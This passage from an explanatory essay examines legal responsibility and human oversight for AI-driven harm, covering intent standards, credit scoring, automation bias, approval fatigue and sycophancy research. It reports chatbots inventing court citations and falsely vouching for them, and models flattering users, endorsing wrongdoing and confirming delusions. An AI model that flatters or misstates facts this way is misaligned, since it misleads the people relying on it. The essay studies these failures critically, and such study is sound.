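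Albergotti and Gbele disagree less than they seem to, because the military could have both used too little AI to compare satellite images and relied too much on AI to assemble the target list. In either case, people chose what the software would do and what to leave unchecked.

### When a rule depends on intent

Whether anyone broke the law at Minab depends heavily on the state of mind that each rule requires:

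| Rule | State of mind required | Does it cover a sincere belief that the school was a base? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to do everything feasible to verify a target | None | Yes, if better checks were feasible |
| Dereliction of duty in US military law | Negligence is enough | Yes, if an individual neglected a duty they knew or should have known about |
| War crime of indiscriminate attack, as the UN mission applied it | Recklessness | Only if the attackers knew of a substantial risk and went ahead |
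| War crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects | Intent and knowledge | No |

Relying on the early findings, Just Security thought a prosecution under the last rule unlikely and a dereliction of duty charge more realistic, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The UN mission was harsher, finding that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* also treats recklessness as sufficient for a war crime, and argues that the strike can't be a "blameless mistake" even if nobody deliberately targeted children.

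In all four rules, the relevant state of mind belongs to a person. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI has no intentions in the human sense. If liability depends on intention, an organisation that replaces a person with a program could therefore escape liability.

In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A newspaper that knowingly prints a false story about a bribe can lose such a case. If a chatbot generates the same story, it has no knowledge of the kind the rule requires, and nobody at the company that built it has seen the story. The politician suffers the same damage but may have nobody to hold liable.

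Ayres and Balkin propose applying *objective standards* to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program. Under an objective standard, a court compares the defendant's conduct with an external benchmark, such as what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant intended. Courts can already presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose *strict liability*, under which a defendant pays even if they weren't careless.

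They also explain why dropping the intent requirement would not sacrifice what it protects. The actual-malice rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs, but a program has no freedom of speech to lose and can't be frightened into silence. They therefore compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist. One could reply that the company can still be frightened and might make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, which would leave its users worse informed.

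An injured person can still lose under an objective standard. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. It found that he had proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and that the chatbot's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist hadn't believed the claim or published it, so nobody had acted on the output in a way that harmed Walters.

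The legal gap that Ayres and Balkin identify opens only when a rule requires intent or knowledge and no person involved had it. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to his victims still has the intent a prosecutor needs, and negligence law does not require intent. Their premise that AI has no intentions is open to dispute, since some agents would pass the causal test for intent that Ward and colleagues propose. But Ayres and Balkin's remedy works whether or not a machine has intentions, so a court could compensate someone without settling that question.

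### Blaming the nearest person

If responsibility lies with people rather than machines, we still have to decide which people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes a recurring answer, which is to blame the human operator even though the operator had limited control over the technology. The blame falls on the operator and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to handle a confusing situation that automation normally spared them. Much of the public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

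Criminal law can have the same effect. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

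Vasquez bore some of the blame, but the crumple-zone criticism is that she alone was blamed, when the but-for test also identifies the people who designed the software and the supervision. The phrase "human error" could have the same effect at Minab if it comes to mean only the last officer who approved the target. Blaming AI can shield people too, as James Lewis argued about programs that supposedly "went rogue". If only Maven were blamed for Minab, nobody would have to explain why the analyst's note never reached the targeting database.

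Whether the nearest person deserves the blame depends partly on whether they had the information, time and authority to act differently. Lawyers who submit invented citations to a court usually have all three. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and the chatbot replied that it was. The judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

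Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had passed 500 cases and was growing by several a day, so the total must be much higher now. Not all of these cases ended in sanctions, and many involved people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case.

No judge in these cases has to decide what the chatbot intended. American federal rules require anyone who signs a court filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. In *Mata*, the judge looked at the lawyers' state of mind and found bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. But a lawyer who sincerely trusts the chatbot has still failed to make a reasonable inquiry. In a 2025 case in the High Court in London, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 authorities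 they cited did not exist. The court held that the solicitor should have checked them himself.

A detective reviewing a face match or an officer reviewing a target often has a harder time checking the machine's output than these lawyers did. Anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation conclusively in a minute. The reviewers at Minab may have had only old images, little time, and no access to the analyst's note.

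### When the score is the decision

A ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice moves responsibility from the person who acts on an output to the company that produced it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and called the details a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

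Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to agree, refuse or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

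The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA itself. Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position must meet one of the regulation's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, and must observe the safeguards that go with it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, these include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

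Suppose the nurse's bank were in the EU and bought its fraud score from an outside supplier. The bank would be drawing strongly on the score, because the clerk had to hold any transfer that scored above 80. The court's reasoning would probably make the supplier responsible for an automated decision, whatever the supplier intended and despite the clerk's presence. However, the ruling concerned a lender's choice about a contract, not a held payment.

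The ruling would not show that the score was wrong, and it would not get her the flat. It is also hard to apply to intermediate cases. A bank that refuses every applicant below a threshold clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to say whether a bank that refuses 60 per cent of them does. The supplier's legal position would then depend on how another company's staff use its product, which the supplier may not be able to see.

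### Would this punish careful developers?

The main objection to objective standards, which disregard what the developer intended, is that they would make careful companies pay for their customers' mistakes. A developer can test a program thoroughly and describe its limits honestly, and a customer may still misread its output or use it for something else. Companies held liable in such cases may withdraw useful products or cover them in warnings that customers ignore.

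The reply is that a duty of reasonable care does not require anyone to prevent every mistake. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. This is close to the clerk's rule for phoning the customer, with everyone's losses counted.

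Suppose a supplier sells its fraud score to 100 banks. Clerks who misread it cause ten wrongful holds a year, each costing a customer £20,000. A plain explanation beside each score would prevent half of them, and a trained adviser at every bank would prevent the rest:

| Precaution | Yearly cost to the supplier | Yearly loss it prevents | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation beside each score | £20,000 | £100,000 | Yes |
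| Trained adviser at every bank, in addition | £5 million | £100,000 | No |

A supplier that prints the explanation has taken reasonable care, even though customers still suffer five wrongful holds a year. If a bank's poor training caused those holds, the bank should answer for them. But a supplier that leaves out the explanation is still responsible when clerks misread the score, because it could have foreseen their mistakes and cheaply prevented many of them.

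The Minab case suggests that such misunderstandings can be foreseeable. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. If a supplier knows that its users wrongly think the software checks for stale data, it could easily add a notice on the screen. There is no public information on whether Palantir knew this or gave such a notice. The same reasoning applies to the Pentagon, which could have told its staff what the software did.

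The objection still has some force because courts apply the formula after the harm has happened, when a precaution that looked excessive beforehand can seem obvious to a jury. Ayres and Balkin's proposal for copyright offers a partial answer. The law would specify reasonable steps for reducing the risk that a model reproduces protected work, and a company that took those steps would have a defence even if some copying still occurred. A similar list for scores and alerts would tell careful developers in advance what they had to do, but it would need regular revision, and companies would have little reason to go beyond it.

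The objection is stronger against strict liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect and a user's mistake together injure a third person, the manufacturer can owe that person full compensation and must then try to recover a share from the user. A careful developer could therefore pay for harm that a customer helped to cause. But the victim still has to show that the product was defective, so the manufacturer is not liable for a customer's mistake alone. Defenders of strict liability usually argue that a manufacturer can spread the cost across all its sales, while an injured person can't. The directive would not help the nurse, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but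 not purely financial loss.

All of these standards depend on evidence that the injured person rarely has. The Horizon defendants had to challenge a presumption that the computer worked while the other side held the error logs. The new directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requires them to presume a defect if it refuses. Only Meta can say what its agent wrote and what the employee checked. The families in Minab are waiting for a report that could show who had the chance to find out the building was a school.

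## Can a person checking the output prevent the harm?

A clerk at the nurse's bank handled the payment after it was scored, and the nurse still lost her flat. *Human oversight* means that a person reviews outputs and can reject them before they take effect. The clerk could review the score but couldn't reject it, because the bank's rules required her to hold any transfer that scored above 80. She might have had to hold the nurse's transfer even if a phone call had convinced her that it was genuine.

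### What a reviewer needs

Besides the authority to refuse, a reviewer needs information that the machine's error hasn't affected. If the seller's bank has reset his account's opening date, a clerk who looks it up will see the same wrong date as the program, but a call to the seller could reveal the mistake. Reviewers also need time. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Finally, reviewers need the skill to recognise a mistake and a reason to look for one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list: power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role.

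A reviewer who lacks information, time, skill, authority or motive will probably let an error through. If each of these five is present for 90 per cent of wrong outputs, independently of the others, the reviewer stops 0.9⁵ of the errors, or about 59 per cent.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overturning outputs that were right. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overturns, then review reduces the number of errors only if

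*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of those removes 30 errors. If she also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 right answers, she adds 38, and the total rises from 50 to 58.

Whether a person can prevent harm depends on how their role is set up as well as on the person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between people who only monitor a system, people who act once at the end, and people who work back and forth with it. It argues that failures are often outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against making that person a scapegoat.

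### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Governments often justify using a risky algorithm by saying that an official will make the final decision. Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require this oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance about faulty or controversial algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

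Green supports the first claim with research showing that people judge the quality of algorithmic advice poorly and often override it in the wrong cases. In Kentucky, for example, judges received risk scores with a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Lack of time adds to the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

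His second claim is that the promise of human oversight lets agencies adopt worse systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on the judges' discretion and on written warnings about the score's limits. Detroit's police chief reasoned similarly in 2020. He admitted that face recognition often picks the wrong person, but said department policy forbade officers to rely on it alone. In an online experiment by Naoki Aoki, published in 2021, people trusted an AI system more when they were told that a human remained involved. This supports part of the argument, but it doesn't show that agencies adopt worse systems as a result.

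*The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that current policies make doubtful assumptions about human judgement, but argues that oversight is still a necessary safeguard. Robodebt partly supports that reply, because the harm grew after the Australian government largely removed officials' checks. Those officials had independent information and the power to get more, which many of the reviewers Green criticises lack.

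Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human checking it proposes. The public would then get to examine and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. The check would therefore happen while people can still reject the whole system. But the people approving it would also need good information, which Australia's cabinet didn't get about Robodebt.

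*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* addresses the same risk, that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. It proposes designing oversight the way democracies design offices whose holders they don't fully trust, with safeguards such as collective decisions and fixed terms.

### Making people decide first

If people lean towards a number after seeing it, one remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals, with advice from a simulated AI. In some versions, the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. In others, participants had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it. The researchers call the last three designs *cognitive forcing functions*, because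 they push people to think about the problem themselves.

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject those designs. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, and the reviewers who most need help may not be among them.

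Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't always stop people from abandoning a right answer. The doctors in Chanda's experiment all answered first, and still sometimes switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. They might have done worse if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment had no group that did.

Investigating flagged transfers before seeing their scores also takes time. If a clerk has 200 to check each day and spends five minutes on each, the work takes nearly 17 hours. The bank could make clerks record a decision before seeing the score for only the largest transfers and a random sample of the rest. It would then at least have a record of how often the score changed a clerk's mind, and in which direction.

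### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer if it makes an error easier to find. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues at Stanford tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, for instance by following a marked path to see whether it crossed a wall. They helped less when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) applies this lesson to government, where an official may lack both the time and the incentive to check an explanation.

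Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

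An explanation meant to expose an error can also repeat it. Suppose the nurse's score came with the note "payee's account is four weeks old". The note gives the clerk a specific fact to check if she can ask the seller when he opened the account. Otherwise, it only makes a wrong score more convincing.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

Reviewers could use their time better with a signal showing which outputs to doubt. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which followed the team's earlier trial with 44 physicians. This time, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The rest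 also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case.

According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the signal's colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange if it was in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80 per cent, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 40 would average 75 and give a red signal.

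Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those would be about 15 points. The improvement is useful, but the interval is wide, and the design can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the colours.

The signal may also work less well on a model's own mistakes. Researchers inserted the errors tested here, so a model could give the faulty recommendation a low rating. GPT-5.1 would be less likely to give its own mistake a low rating, and the other two models might make the same mistake. If all three rated the same wrong diagnosis with full confidence, the light would be green.

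A gain in a trial where half the advice is wrong also does not guarantee a gain in a clinic. Suppose the signals raised scores by 18 points on cases with wrong advice but lowered them by 3 on cases with right advice, because some doctors became too suspicious. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost what the trial found. If only 5 per cent of the advice were wrong, the same signals would lower the average score by about 2 points.

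### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

A doctor who lets a machine find problems may get worse at finding them herself. *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, with direct evidence of this in clinicians. It concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

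The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

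Other changes might explain the drop in detection. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could have affected the results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against blaming AI alone. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Yet trials usually find that AI raises detection while it is in use, as *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed.

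A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
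|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The comparable figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below the Norwegian interval, but the two studies counted different types of growths.

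Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate even while they were using it. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, because a reviewer normally keeps using the system she is supposed to check.

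### The same kind of machine in two organisations

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the two services prepared people to use them:

| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Automatic engagement by default | Preference for human decisions |
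| Training | Criticised for rote drills | Emphasised that equipment could fail |
| Fatal error | Misidentified coalition aircraft, Iraq war, 2003 | Crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, 1988 |
| Was the machine right? | No | Yes |
| Deaths | 3 | Nearly 300 |

The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified. The operators had the authority to refuse, but their training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to do so.

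In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. Scepticism towards the machine didn't protect the passengers, because the crew replaced a correct output with a wrong judgement.

These cases show that a service can move the risk from one kind of error to the other. They can't show which policy is safer, because the two ships had different missions, as did the batteries, and fatal errors are rare. What people do when they distrust the machine also matters. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, but still told crews to assume an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct reply and time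 was short.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent gives its reviewer a stream of actions to approve instead of a single score. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 permission requests a day from a coding agent, and one in 1,000 would do serious damage if approved. Spending 30 seconds on each request takes 100 minutes a day, and a dangerous one arrives every five days on average. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9 per cent of the time but will also approve every dangerous request, such as one to delete a database.

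*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make good oversight harder. Users have to follow long plans and fast-changing records while doing their own work, and they develop *approval fatigue*, in which they stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper's summary is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *irony of automation* (1983). As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice but must still take over in the hardest cases.

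Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission, group related actions into one review, and have software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that stay the same even as the agent's work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking properly.

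One of their proposals is for employers to plant known errors, which directly changes the reviewer's incentive to check. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The payments team stopped making its £15 phone calls once only 2 per cent of flags were wrong. If planted errors raised the share of wrong flags to 5 per cent, and the team paid the same £500 for missing a planted error as for a real one, a call would save it £22.50. The team would then start calling again, which would benefit real customers.

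People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. The claim that oversight itself erodes the necessary skills also goes further than the colonoscopy evidence, which is mixed. Their position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so most of the remedies still need testing on people who supervise agents. The paper also warns about training agents on tired reviewers' approvals, which could favour errors that reviewers don't notice.

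### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

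Knowing that a system can fail doesn't reliably prevent people from following its errors. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could fail, and most still followed its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer also decides how many cases they review in an hour, which a provider's warning doesn't change.

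The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell whether someone was "aware". Reviewers' performance is easier to measure. The Parliament Magazine article called for the Act to require tests of human oversight. Such a test could give reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs under normal time pressure, then count the errors they caught and the right outputs they overturned.

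Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from the rule as disproportionate. A second person helps only if the two really work separately, since two-person crews in Skitka's experiments missed as many problems as people working alone.

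None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

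Neither date would help the nurse, even if her bank were in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 would not require the bank to let its clerk overrule the score.

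## What does a goal in the machine add to the danger?

If the bank had let its clerk overrule the fraud score, she could have released the nurse's payment, and the program would have kept calculating scores as before. A system with a goal might react to the change, because a clerk who can refuse its output can also interfere with the outcome it is pursuing.

### From a division to an agent

The systems in the earlier cases differ in how far they choose what they do for the sake of its results:

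| System | What determines its output | Can it intend an outcome, by the causal test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calculation, such as Robodebt's averaging | A formula that someone wrote | No |
| Trained predictor, such as the fraud score | Patterns in past records | No, unless its training rewards results that it causes |
| Chatbot trained on human approval | Patterns in text, adjusted towards replies that people rated well | Debatable |
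| Agent that pursues a task | The results it expects from its actions | Yes |

A predictor becomes more like an agent if developers train it on the consequences of its own forecasts, as with the lending model that could lower its error by causing defaults. A chatbot becomes an agent when a company gives it a task and the means to carry it out, such as permission to run code.

Systems lower in the table haven't necessarily done more harm. Robodebt's arithmetic produced false debts for about 433,000 people, while most agent failures in the Agent Incident Registry hurt nobody.

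### Chatbots that agree too much

Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. The Decoder gives an example from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user they had done nothing wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

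In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how such replies affect people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in Science (2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In each experiment, some people got replies that endorsed what they had done in a conflict and others got replies that criticised it. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

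| Experiment | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b: imagined conflict, adviser labelled as a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3: real conflict from the participant's life, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreeable ones. Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better and said they were more likely to return for advice.

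The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or none, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, and a participant who had been in the right could reasonably refuse to apologise.

Experiment 2b comes close to the comparison that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu found missing from the trial of doctors. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but replies that agreed with them swayed them about as much either way. So for advice about personal conflicts, the effect doesn't seem specific to machines, although a modest difference might not show up in groups of about 200 people.

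Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since it is the average of their results on three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). For the set that produced the 51, the researchers picked Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero.

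### How approval can favour agreement

Chatbots can learn to flatter without anyone wanting them to mislead people. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict which one people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. Suppose that raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user to an honest one in 60 per cent of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of this training, its ideal result is

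odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^(1/β)

where β measures how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If the chatbot agreed half the time at first and β is 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it now agrees 88 per cent of the time. The training has turned a mild preference among raters into a strong habit.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

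It is hard to settle whether a flattering chatbot intends anything. Suppose one pursues a man's approval and tells him he was right to read his wife's messages. By the causal test, it intends his approval, because it would have no reason to agree with him if his approval were guaranteed whatever it wrote. His false belief that he was right is only a side effect, because agreeing would still please him more than disagreeing even if he were certain to keep that belief. But if he approves only of replies that convince him, the belief becomes a means to approval, and the chatbot intends the belief too.

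The finished chatbot may simply produce the kind of reply that approval made common during training, without pursuing approval itself, much as the fraud score produces numbers that match past records. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test could provide some evidence. For instance, a tester could tell the chatbot that the user has already given it top marks and check whether it becomes more critical. But the chatbot could change its reply for other reasons, as GPT-4 did when a user named an explosive.

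### Flattery in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Claude models also made several of the classifications, rating whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720), there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent (about 270), there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users appeared to end relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude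 had endorsed. Others sent messages it had drafted and immediately regretted them.

Claude rarely invented these distortions. More often, users brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

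Sharma and colleagues think they probably underestimated how often users came to harm, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. But false alarms could inflate the figures. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the 0.048 per cent. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

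Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion. Their ratings were also above average when they had adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted against their values. This makes sense, because people often know when they regret a message but can't complain about a false belief they still hold.

These ratings suggest that training on approval would make the problem worse, but another experiment in the study complicates that conclusion. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts and kept the one scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This didn't change the rate of harmful replies much. A preference model therefore doesn't necessarily amplify users' taste for agreement, though this one didn't correct it either.

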